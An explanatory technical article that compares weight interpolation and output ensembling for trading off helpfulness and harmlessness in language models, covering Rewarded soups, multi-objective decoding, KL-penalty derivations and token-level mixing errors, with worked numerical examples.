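# Averaging model weights or mixing model outputs to trade off alignment objectives

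## What are the two ways of combining models trained for different objectives?

Weight interpolation and output ensembling are two ways of combining language models trained for different objectives, such as giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. Weight interpolation averages the models' parameters to produce one new model. Output ensembling runs all the models on the same input and combines their predictions. With either method, a developer trains one model per objective and can then adjust the balance between the objectives without further training.

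A company might fine-tune (train further) two copies of a general chat model, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If a customer wants helpfulness to count for 70 per cent and harmlessness for 30, neither copy provides that balance. In the experiments of *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts, so it had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score. Researchers often study this pair of objectives. For example, the comparisons in *LLMdoctor* (2026) include helpfulness and harmlessness models both derived from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

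Lee, Cho and Park (2026) give an example of an intermediate balance in *Which Preferences to Train On?* They trained a single model that takes the desired balance as part of its prompt, and asked it which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed game such as deer, ducks and elk. At 50:50, it still listed game but added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. The balance matters less on innocuous prompts. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), raising the share of harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.8 left the advice unchanged (apologise, listen, take responsibility) and mostly made the tone more cautious.

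### From parameters to the next token

A language model is a neural network. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them; engineers also call them weights. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the response so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, z(s) for every token s in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

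π(s) = exp(z(s)) / (sum of exp(z(s′)) over all tokens s′)

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. So the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the response and repeats the computation.

To make an objective-specific model, the developer needs a reward r(x, y), a number that scores a complete response y to a prompt x. Usually another model, trained on human judgements, supplies the score. The developer then adjusts the parameters to maximise

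E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over responses drawn from the model π. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own responses, so it grows as π moves away from the reference model π_ref, the common starting point. The number β sets how much that movement costs. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give the usual reason for the penalty: unrestrained pursuit of a reward can make a model worse. Two widely used training methods aim at this same objective. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates responses and scores them, while DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

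The customer's wish becomes a list of preference coefficients, w = (0.7, 0.3), which are non-negative and sum to one. If one plots every achievable model by helpfulness and harmlessness, the Pareto front is the outer edge, where a model can't gain on one axis without losing on the other. Different coefficients should pick out different points on that edge.

### Three averages

A model's parameters determine its logits through many nonlinear layers, and softmax converts the logits to probabilities. One can average the parameters, logits, or probabilities of several models.

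Weight interpolation averages at the start:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

If some parameter is 0.50 in the helpfulness model and 0.40 in the harmlessness model, it becomes 0.47 in the 70:30 model. Since the coefficients sum to one, this equals the reference model plus 70 per cent of the change from helpfulness training and 30 per cent of the change from harmlessness training.

Averaging probabilities happens at the other end, after each model has done all its work:

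π(s) = w₁π₁(s) + … + wₙπₙ(s)

Logit mixing averages one step earlier, before the softmax:

z(s) = w₁z₁(s) + … + wₙzₙ(s)

Each model's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The constants cancel, and what remains after the softmax is a geometric mixture, a product of powers that one rescales to sum to one:

π(s) ∝ π₁(s)^(w₁) · … · πₙ(s)^(wₙ)

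The two kinds of output ensembling can disagree even about the most likely token. Suppose somebody asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and only three first tokens are possible. "Spray" opens a set of instructions, "Before" opens an answer that starts with a warning, and "Sorry" opens a refusal. With made-up probabilities for the two models and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the arithmetic gives:

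| First token | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Average of probabilities | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 70% | 1% | 49.3% | 37.5% |
| Before | 29% | 29% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Sorry | 1% | 70% | 21.7% | 6.9% |

Averaging probabilities preserves any token to which either model gives a high probability, whereas mixing logits shifts the choice towards a token that is reasonably probable under both. This is because logit mixing takes a geometric mean, which, as *When to Ensemble* (2025) notes, heavily penalises a token to which any single model gives a low probability. The helpfulness model gives "spray" a high probability, but the harmlessness model gives it only 1 per cent, which, raised to the power 0.3, cuts the token's score to about a quarter.

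Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the average of probabilities coverage-seeking and the geometric mixture consensus-seeking. They show that, among all distributions Φ, the average of probabilities minimises the weighted sum of KL(πᵢ ‖ Φ), while the geometric mixture minimises the weighted sum of KL(Φ ‖ πᵢ). In the geometric case, the combined distribution is on the left of the KL divergence, as the trained model is in the KL penalty, which is partly why logit mixing suits models trained with that penalty.

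*Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang et al., 2026) proves that sampling from an average of the models' probabilities is equivalent to choosing one model at random for each token, with the averaging coefficients as the probabilities, and sampling from that model alone. With a 70:30 average, the helpfulness model writes about seven tokens in ten and the harmlessness model writes the rest. Sampling this way saves computation, since only one model has to produce each token. But the result makes averaging probabilities look less attractive as a compromise, because each token comes from one specialist or the other.

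Unlike output mixing, weight interpolation gives probabilities that can't be computed from the table's two columns of model probabilities, because the averaged parameters have to be run through the whole network first. The formula also doesn't guarantee a sensible result. The method depends on the models' weights being close together, in which case the averaged model behaves roughly like an ensemble of the two models' outputs.

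### The two recipes

The best-known form of weight interpolation for this problem comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. It has three phases:

1. Training. Fine-tune one copy of a shared pre-trained model on each reward. The runs are independent and can take place on separate machines.
2. Selection. Choose the coefficients and average the parameters. If the user has stated a preference, the simplest choice is to use it directly, so that a 70:30 preference gives coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. If not, sample many sets of coefficients, build the averaged model for each, score them all on validation examples by the user's own criterion, and keep the best.
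3. Inference. Run the averaged model as one would run any other.

In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found both ways of choosing the coefficients close to optimal. For their language experiments, they started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and used PPO to train low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen network. Averaging changes only the adapters, because the frozen parameters are identical in every copy.

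The matching recipe for outputs is multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues. It begins with the same kind of training, one model per reward, each with a penalty for leaving the same reference model. After that nothing merges:

1. Give the prompt, and the response so far, to every objective-specific model.
2. Collect each model's logits for the next token, multiply them by that model's coefficient and add them up.
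3. Take the token with the highest total and append it to the single shared response.
4. Repeat until the chosen token is the one that marks the end of the response.

The full procedure can also keep several partial responses and return the one that scores best at the end, as in ordinary beam search, but using the combined score instead of a single model's. For models trained with the ordinary KL penalty, the rule is exactly the logit mixing defined above. *LLMdoctor*, for example, describes it as combining token probabilities, which a reader could easily mistake for taking their arithmetic average.

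Weight interpolation applies the coefficients before generation starts, so changing the mix from 70:30 to 60:40 requires averaging the parameters again, but no new training. MOD applies the coefficients during decoding, so the same trained models can be used unchanged for any mix.

### Retraining as the standard of comparison

Both recipes stand in for a more direct procedure. Once the customer has named the coefficients, the company could go back to the reference model and train it on the weighted reward itself, maximising

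E[w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The literature calls this multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), or MORLHF when the rewards come from human feedback. It directly optimises what the customer asked for. If training found the true maximum and every coefficient was positive, the result would be Pareto-optimal among models at least as close to the reference model, because any such model that gained on one reward and lost on none would have a higher total.

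Every new set of coefficients needs its own training run and stored model. Varying the coefficients in steps of 0.1 gives 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three, and 1,001 for five. A coarser grid is a poor alternative because a small change in preference can shift the best solution a long way, as Rame and colleagues point out. On a harmlessness and helpfulness task with a seven-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues measured 101.94 GPU hours for eleven retrained models, compared with 18.53 for the two models that Rewarded soups needs.

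Retraining is thus the usual yardstick, and a combination that matches it with a fraction of the training compute has done well. But nobody knows the true Pareto front of a real language model, and real training runs stop short of the true maximum, so a combination can also beat retraining. For example, in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained two adapters together while varying the coefficients, then mixed the adapters in equal parts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the mixture scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the stronger of their specialists, retrained for a fixed balance, scored 5.040 and 7.747. A combination that falls on the retrained front therefore loses little compared with ordinary practice, but a better result may still be achievable.

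### What decides between them

*Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names two goals for any method of this kind, Pareto optimality and controllability. Pareto optimality concerns how close the combined model comes to the best available mix of rewards. Both methods may fall short of this goal because the developer trains models only for the extremes and uses a formula to produce everything in between, so a 70:30 model has never been trained against a 70:30 reward.

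A method can produce excellent compromises but still give poor control over which one you get. For example, 70:30 might behave much like 95:5, with all the change happening within a narrow range of settings. The coefficients only set how much each reward counts in a sum, so a 70 per cent weight on helpfulness doesn't guarantee that the answers will be 70 per cent helpful. If one reward has a larger numerical scale than the other, it will dominate the sum at settings that look balanced.

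Weight interpolation requires models with the same architecture and a shared starting point, because otherwise the parameters it averages do not correspond. Logit mixing requires only a shared vocabulary, so it can combine models of different sizes. But it has to run every model for each token, so a company with five objectives would run five models, while weight interpolation always runs one.

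## Why does mixing log-probabilities serve a weighted sum of rewards?

Training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. So the log-probability of a response under the trained model equals its log-probability under the reference model plus the reward divided by β, up to a constant. Adding log-probabilities therefore adds rewards. If each model is the exact optimum for its own reward, a weighted sum of their log-probabilities, unlike an average of their probabilities, gives the model that perfect training on the same weighted sum of rewards would produce.

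### What the KL penalty does to the reference model

With Σ standing for a sum over all complete responses y to one prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets looks like a probability distribution, but it doesn't sum to one. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

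π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting π\* into the formula for J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only maximizer. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this proof, assuming that Z is finite and that all the models give positive probability to the same responses. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

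Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π\* is the posterior. They also point out that without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

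This example returns to the wasps' nest question, but with three complete answers instead of three first tokens: a refusal, a careful answer with instructions and warnings, and a blunt answer with instructions alone. With β = 1, the products π_ref · exp(r) for the helpfulness model are 0.2 × 1, 0.3 × 7.39 and 0.5 × 20.09. Their sum is Z = 12.46, and dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in the fifth column. The last column is calculated in the same way from the harmlessness rewards.

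| Answer | Reference model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.597 |
| Careful | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0.178 | 0.329 |
| Blunt | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0.806 | 0.074 |

### One reward: changing β after training

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

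Anyone who has both models can therefore recover the reward of every response, up to a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this to change the strength of the penalty after training, a method they call DeRa. Suppose a developer has trained a model with penalty β and wants to know how it would have turned out with penalty β/λ. The optimum for the new penalty is proportional to π_ref · exp(λr/β). Substituting the recovered reward gives

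π_ref · (π\* / π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π\*^λ

which is a geometric mixture of the reference model and the trained one. In logits, it is λ times the trained model's logits plus (1 − λ) times the reference model's.

The mixture is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.5 doubles the effective penalty. In the wasps example, this turns the helpfulness model into (0.06, 0.25, 0.69), exactly what training with β = 2 would have given. Setting λ to 2 halves the penalty and gives (0.001, 0.075, 0.924). The reference model then has a coefficient of −1, so the mixture extrapolates beyond the two models.

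Real models follow the formula fairly well. Liu and colleagues trained a summariser (T5-Large, on Reddit posts) with a penalty of β = 0.1, used DeRa to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, and retrained a separate model at each penalty. They had another language model, PaLM 2, judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models had similar win rates, even under extrapolation. DeRa matched retraining less well on a second measure, how often a model gave the summary that people preferred a higher average log-probability per token, and the gap widened as λ rose above 1. Extrapolation multiplies any error in the trained model's log-probabilities by λ, so some loss of accuracy is expected. When Liu and colleagues asked a mixture of two Zephyr-7B chat models how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0, warned against it at λ = 1, and produced a garbled warning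 at λ = 10.

### Several rewards

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the argument to a weighted sum of rewards. With two rewards, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref · exp((w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β)

Each objective-specific model reveals its own reward, since rᵢ = β log(πᵢ/π_ref) plus a constant. Inserting both rewards cancels β and leaves

π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^(w₁) · (π₂/π_ref)^(w₂) = π_ref^(1−w₁−w₂) · π₁^(w₁) · π₂^(w₂)

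The preference coefficients sum to one, so the exponent of π_ref is zero and the reference model cancels out of the formula. The result is MOD's geometric mixture, which a developer can compute from the models' outputs without the reference model or the rewards.

If the coefficients don't sum to one, the reference model stays in the formula. For example, a developer who wants both rewards at full strength, with coefficients of 1 and 1, has to compute π₁ · π₂ / π_ref. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) extends the same algebra to include a penalty shared by all N rewards. It represents the penalty with one extra model, so the result is still a weighted sum of token logits, now over N + 1 models.

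With equal coefficients in the wasps example, the weighted rewards are 1.5, 2 and 1.5. The true optimum in the table below comes from these rewards and the reference model. The last two columns use only the probabilities of the two objective-specific models.

| Answer | Weighted reward | True optimum | Geometric mixture | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.306 |
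| Careful | 2.0 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.254 |
| Blunt | 1.5 | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.440 |

The careful answer has the highest weighted reward, and the geometric mixture raises its probability from 0.30 in the reference model to 0.41. Averaging the probabilities lowers it to 0.25, because each specialist gives the careful answer its second-highest probability and averaging favours the specialists' most probable answers, as it did with single tokens.

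The average does worse here than the untouched reference model. Its expected weighted reward is 1.63, compared with 1.65 for the reference model and 1.71 for the geometric mixture. After subtracting the KL penalty, the scores are 1.59, 1.65 and 1.68. Other rewards would change the size of the gap between the average and the geometric mixture, but the average could never score higher on this objective, because the geometric mixture maximizes it.

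This result applies to the probabilities of complete responses, and applying the rule one token at a time, as MOD does, introduces error. The derivation also does not involve model parameters, so it gives no support to weight interpolation. Shi and colleagues prove separately that averaged parameters can miss the optimum.

### Penalties other than KL

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which measure the distance between two models as

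Σ π_ref(y) · f(π(y) / π_ref(y))

for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, looked for alternatives because models trained with the usual penalty tend to give less varied responses. They showed that for many choices of f, one can still read the reward from the trained model:

r(y) = β · f′(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant

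Here f′ is the slope of f. For the KL penalty the slope is log u + 1, which is where the logarithm in logit mixing comes from. Shi and colleagues use the general version to extend MOD. To combine several models, one takes the ratio of each model's probability to the reference model's, averages the slopes at those ratios with the preference coefficients, and converts the result back into a probability:

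π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σᵢ wᵢ f′(πᵢ(y) / π_ref(y)) − c )

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Different penalties therefore call for different kinds of average:

| Penalty | Slope f′(u) | Barrier function? | Mixing rule, leaving out c |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in PPO and DPO | log u + 1 | Yes | Geometric mean |
| Forward KL (the two models swapped) | −1/u | Yes | Harmonic mean |
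| α-divergence, with α between 0 and 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | Yes | Power mean with exponent −α |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | log(2u/(1+u)) | Yes | A formula that still involves π_ref |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | No | Arithmetic mean, if no response has zero probability |

For the KL penalty, c only rescales the probabilities, so omitting it does no harm. For most other penalties, c is inside the inverse function, and computing it would require going through every possible response. MOD omits c for those penalties too.

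Theorem 1 in Shi and colleagues' paper justifies the omission for a developer who wants the single best response rather than a random sample. They restate the goal as finding the response with the highest probability under the reference model, among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. They then prove that the response with the highest score under the simplified rule solves this problem for a certain threshold. The score is the reference model's probability multiplied by an increasing function of the weighted reward, so a response with a higher reference probability and at least as much reward would score higher than the top-scoring response, which is impossible.

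The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the user doesn't choose the threshold, which is the weighted reward of whichever response is most probable under the mixture. In the wasps example, that is the blunt answer, with a probability of 0.419 against 0.414 for the careful one. Its weighted reward is 1.5. All three answers reach that threshold, and the blunt one is the most probable under the reference model, so the theorem holds. But a program that always returns the mixture's most probable response would always give the blunt answer, whereas sampling from the mixture would give the careful one 41 per cent of the time.

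### Why the penalty must be a barrier

The third column of the table shows whether f is a barrier function, meaning that its slope has no finite value at zero. For the penalties marked "Yes", the slope falls towards minus infinity as a response's probability approaches zero, so the penalty rises ever more steeply as the remaining probability is removed. A model trained to the optimum therefore leaves every response some probability, and the reward can be inferred from that amount. With a finite slope, a large enough difference in reward pushes the probability to exactly zero, and it is then impossible to tell from the model whether the response's reward was slightly too low or far too low.

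In the extreme case of no penalty at all, the helpfulness model in the wasps example would always be blunt and the harmlessness model would always refuse. The careful answer, which is the best compromise, would have zero probability in both. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with four responses. The first has a reward of 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second has the reverse. Of the remaining two, one scores 0 on both objectives and the other scores ½ on both. With equal coefficients, the response that scores ½ is the best. But one specialist always gives the first response and the other always gives the second, regardless of which remaining response scores ½, so no way of combining the specialists can pick the best response in both cases.

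Their Theorem 3 generalises this to every f that isn't a barrier function. If a procedure sees only the reference model, the objective-specific models and the preference coefficients, rewards over four or more responses can be chosen to make its shortfall arbitrarily large, both in weighted reward and after subtracting the penalty. The theorem covers weight interpolation as well as output ensembling. Shi and colleagues conclude that developers who want to combine models shouldn't train them with chi-squared or total variation penalties.

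This is a worst case, though, in which the rewards can be made as large as the proof requires. When the differences in reward are small enough that a chi-squared penalty leaves every response some probability, the models still contain all the information needed to find the optimum. The slope is then a straight line, so averaging slopes is the same as averaging probabilities. Averaging probabilities therefore gives the exact optimum for this penalty, although developers seldom use it.

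### When the models fall short of the optimum

The derivation assumes that each model is the exact optimum for its reward, which real training doesn't achieve. For the KL penalty, Theorem 4 in Shi and colleagues' paper bounds the resulting error. Suppose that, for every response, each trained model's log-probability is within L of its optimum's, and that the KL divergence from the reference model to each of the trained and optimal models is at most C. Then the KL divergence from the mixture to the optimum for the weighted sum of rewards is at most 2 · exp(C) · L. By the formula for J above, multiplying this divergence by β gives the mixture's loss on the training objective.

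Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because the penalty and early stopping keep models near the reference. But L applies to complete responses, so errors add up across tokens. If a model is off by 0.01 on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, L is 2. With C = 1, the bound is about 11, which is too loose to be very reassuring.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proves a tighter bound. Even a poorly trained model is the exact optimum for the reward β log(πᵢ/π_ref), which the paper calls its implicit reward. The geometric mixture of complete responses is therefore the exact optimum for the weighted sum of implicit rewards. If this sum differs from the weighted sum of the rewards the developer intended by at most ε for every response, apart from a constant for each prompt, the mixture loses at most 2ε on the objective. In the terms of Theorem 4, ε is βL,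 so the KL divergence is at most 2L, without the factor exp(C). A refinement in the same appendix lowers this to L²/2 when L is below 4. In the example with 200 tokens, the bound falls from 11 to 2.

Implicit rewards also explain why one can mix in models trained without an explicit reward. Shi and colleagues include models from supervised fine-tuning by assuming that such training maximises some underlying reward with a KL penalty.

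Trained models appear to fall far short of the true optima. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) used up to 10,000 sampled responses per prompt to estimate the highest reward that any model could reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model. The models they trained for summarisation and safety with PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares responses within a group) all fell well below this limit at every divergence tested. Generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, but took almost 10,000 responses per prompt at the highest divergences.

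Theory alone therefore can't establish that mixing imitates retraining. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on single rewards, mixing them, and comparing each mixture with a model trained on the combined reward. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they tried coefficients of 50:50, 75:25 and 25:75. In all three cases the mixture was closer to the retrained model than the reference model was, but the mixture's median KL divergence from the retrained model was still 58 per cent of the reference model's. It was 29 per cent in a second experiment, which combined up to four general reward models. Across both experiments, the mixtures achieved between 78 and 108 per cent of retraining's gain in reward.

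Results were less consistent for models trained with DPO on simple properties of the text, such as readability or vocabulary. The mixtures' rewards were close to those of the retrained models, but their responses were closer to the retrained models' than the reference model's were in only 13 of 32 cases. So a mixture can be used to estimate how much reward retraining would gain, but not necessarily which responses the retrained model would give.

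In the experiments on text properties, which used GRPO as well as DPO, Hamidieh and colleagues also had to strengthen the mixtures. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, and DPO uses only which response in a pair is better. Both discard the size of the reward, so every trained model moves about equally far from the reference model. When two specialists move in different directions, their changes partly cancel, and the mixture stays too close to the reference. Multiplying the combined change by a factor γ corrects this. It has the same effect as lowering the penalty from β to β/γ, an adjustment DeRa makes for a single reward.

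The last two assumptions are that the objective-specific models share a reference model and a value of β. If they start from different reference models, the mixture is the optimum relative to a geometric mixture of those references, which may not be a model anyone wanted to stay close to. If their values of β differ, the exponent becomes w₁r₁/β₁ + w₂r₂/β₂, so the reward of the model trained with the weaker penalty gets more weight than its coefficient alone would give it.

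## What goes wrong when the mixing is done one token at a time?

Mixing log-probabilities gives the best compromise only when it is applied to complete responses. No program can do this directly, because it would have to rescale the result over every possible response. MOD and similar methods instead mix and rescale at each token, which introduces an error. A model's probability for the next token depends on how that model would continue the response, but the mixture will continue it differently. Token-level mixing therefore favours openings that each model could continue in a way that serves its own objective, even when those continuations are incompatible.

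### A worked example

Suppose a response starts with A or B, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. B ends the response. After A comes either C or D, again with a probability of 0.5 each. Starting with A means serving one objective fully and the other not at all, while B is fairly good for both. With β = 1 and equal coefficients, the numbers are:

| Response | Reference model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | True optimum | Token-level mixing |
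|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 0.683 | 0.013 | 0.189 | 0.348 |
| AD | 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.683 | 0.189 | 0.348 |
| B | 0.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.622 | 0.305 |

Both models start with A 70 per cent of the time, Model 1 because it then chooses C almost every time and gets a reward of 4, and Model 2 because it then chooses D. The mixture therefore starts with A 70 per cent of the time too. But after A, one model favours C and the other favours D, so the mixture makes them equally likely. Either way the weighted reward is 2, compared with 2.5 for B. Token-level mixing chooses B only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the true optimum.

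Mixing does worse here than using the reference model unchanged. The mixture's expected weighted reward is 2.15, while the reference model's is 2.25 and the true optimum's is 2.31. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, starts with A every time and gets a weighted reward of 2. Better training wouldn't help, because each model is already exactly optimal for its own reward.

### The missing factor

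The exact probability of a next token s comes from adding up the mixture's scores for all the responses that begin with s. Writing y for a continuation, this gives

π(s) ∝ π₁(s)^(w₁) · π₂(s)^(w₂) · O(s)

O(s) = Σ π₁(y|s)^(w₁) · π₂(y|s)^(w₂), summed over all continuations y

Without O(s), this is token-level mixing. O(s) measures how much the two models' continuations overlap after s. It equals 1 if they are identical and approaches zero as they overlap less. In the example, O(B) is 1 and O(A) is 2 · √(0.982 × 0.018), or about 0.266. Multiplying A's 0.695 by 0.266 gives 0.185, while B keeps its 0.305. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, B has the correct probability, 0.62.

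Token-level mixing loses this factor because the softmax rescales the probabilities of C and D to sum to one. Without that rescaling, their low sum would make an opening less likely when the models disagree about what follows it.

Computing O(s) exactly would require going through every continuation. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that methods that steer a single model with a reward at each token have the same difficulty. None of those methods matches the exact next-token probabilities either.

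### How large is the error in real models?

Chan and colleagues show the effect with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the probabilities to look for people who are both. Token-level mixing gave too little probability to "Carl Sagan" and too much to "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. They also scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the response-level mixture and only 0.090 with the token-level one. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because a search based on token-level scores had selected the 200 completions, which leaves less variation in the token-level scores.

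DeRa, the method for changing β after training, also mixes token by token, but it matches retrained models much more closely than this would suggest. Liu and colleagues first tried it on a toy task with a known reward, training T5-small, a small text model, to write summaries. A summary of 40 to 50 tokens earned a reward of 0, and any other length earned −1. Across a range of penalties, DeRa and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. The close win rates in the Reddit summarisation test also suggest that DeRa approximates retraining well.

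However, DeRa is an easier case than MOD, because it mixes a model with its own reference instead of with a specialist in something else. In the A/B example, mixing Model 1 with the reference at λ = 0.5 chooses B 40 per cent of the time, instead of the exact 45 per cent. The error for the two specialists was far larger, 30 per cent instead of the exact 62. DeRa's success is therefore only weak evidence that token-level mixing works for conflicting objectives.

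The example also suggests why extrapolation is riskier. At λ = 2, token-level mixing chooses B 16 per cent of the time instead of 9, so the error has changed direction. The missing factor is at most 1 when λ is between 0 and 1, but above that range it is at least 1 and has no upper limit. This could explain part of the gap that grew above λ = 1 in the Reddit test, alongside errors in the trained model.

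### Comparing whole responses

Shi and colleagues acknowledge among MOD's limitations that decoding token by token from a distribution over responses may make the results worse. Their Theorem 1 concerns the best complete response, and they introduce greedy search as a shortcut that they expect to reduce performance only slightly. In the A/B example, the best response under the theorem is B, which has the highest response-level score, but greedy search never finds it.

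Beam search can help. If the program keeps the two best partial responses, it still has both A and B after the first step. It then compares the combined scores of the complete responses, which are 0.305 for B and 0.092 for each of AC and AD, and returns B. This works only if the program adds the models' log-probabilities and leaves the totals unscaled. The program also has to keep the good opening until the disagreement shows up, which may take many more tokens than in this example.

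For random sampling, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several partial responses in parallel and keeps a running score for each:

1. Extend every partial response by a token drawn from the token-level mixture.
2. Multiply its score by the sum that the softmax would otherwise have rescaled to one.
3. When the scores become too uneven, draw a new set of partial responses in proportion to them, so that high-scoring ones multiply and low-scoring ones drop out.

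Out of 100 responses in the A/B example, about 70 would start with A and 30 with B. The score of each A response would drop to 0.27, leaving B with about 62 per cent of the total score. The method gets closer to the exact mixture as the number of parallel responses grows.

Chan and colleagues ran it with ten parallel responses, mostly on tasks with checkable answers such as school mathematics and database queries. For geometric mixtures, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation was closer. However, they combined different prompts or different general-purpose models, not models trained for competing rewards. Using ten responses also requires roughly ten times as much generation, on top of running every model.

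### Predicting the final reward

Another repair is to estimate how good the eventual response will be. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a value model for this, which they call a prefix scorer. Its output V(s) is the average reward of the responses that the reference model would produce after adding token s. At each step, the program samples from

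π(s) ∝ π_ref(s) · exp(V(s)/β)

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" describes two ways to train the value model. The first is to generate complete responses with the reference model and train the value model to predict the final reward from each partial response. The second, CD-Q, moves the value of each partial response towards the average value one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response. CD-Q can learn from existing responses.

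The value model can also score blocks of text instead of single tokens. The reference model generates K alternative blocks of M tokens, the program keeps the block with the highest value, and the process repeats. In experiments, this reached the same reward as choosing the best of several complete responses, with as few as one-tenth as many alternatives at each step.

Given the weighted reward in the A/B example, a value model would output 2 for A and 2.5 for B. The formula then gives B a probability of 62 per cent, which is correct only because both continuations of A have the same weighted reward. For reward 1 alone, V(A) is still 2, the average of 4 and 0, so the formula again gives B 62 per cent, but the true optimum is 30 per cent. The error arises because V(A) averages over the reference model's continuations, while the guided model will write the rest and will steer towards C.

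Mudgal and colleagues themselves note that their token-level objective is more restrictive than the usual one for complete responses. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, replace the average with the value that the response-level optimum requires:

V\*(s) = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The average E is again over the reference model's continuations, but the exponential gives more influence to those with high reward. For reward 1 in the example, V\*(A) is 3.33, which restores the correct 30 per cent for B.

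To estimate V\*, Zhou and colleagues train a value model to predict the whole distribution of final rewards, so the same model works for any β. They also add training examples in which the guided model writes the opening of a response and the reference model finishes it. Without these examples, the training data might include few of the openings the value model has to evaluate in use.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Q♯ reached higher accuracy than controlled decoding while staying closer to the reference model. But the simpler values aren't always worse. In a puzzle where the first step determines whether a path can reach its goal, both methods were almost perfectly accurate, while several methods that retrain the language model did no better than guessing.

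A value model can be much smaller than the model it guides. Zhou and colleagues used one with a billion parameters to guide a model with 70 billion. But scoring every token in the vocabulary would still take a lot of compute, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the reference model's most probable candidates. A token outside that shortlist can't be chosen, even if the value model would have rated it highly.

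### Values or rewards at each token?

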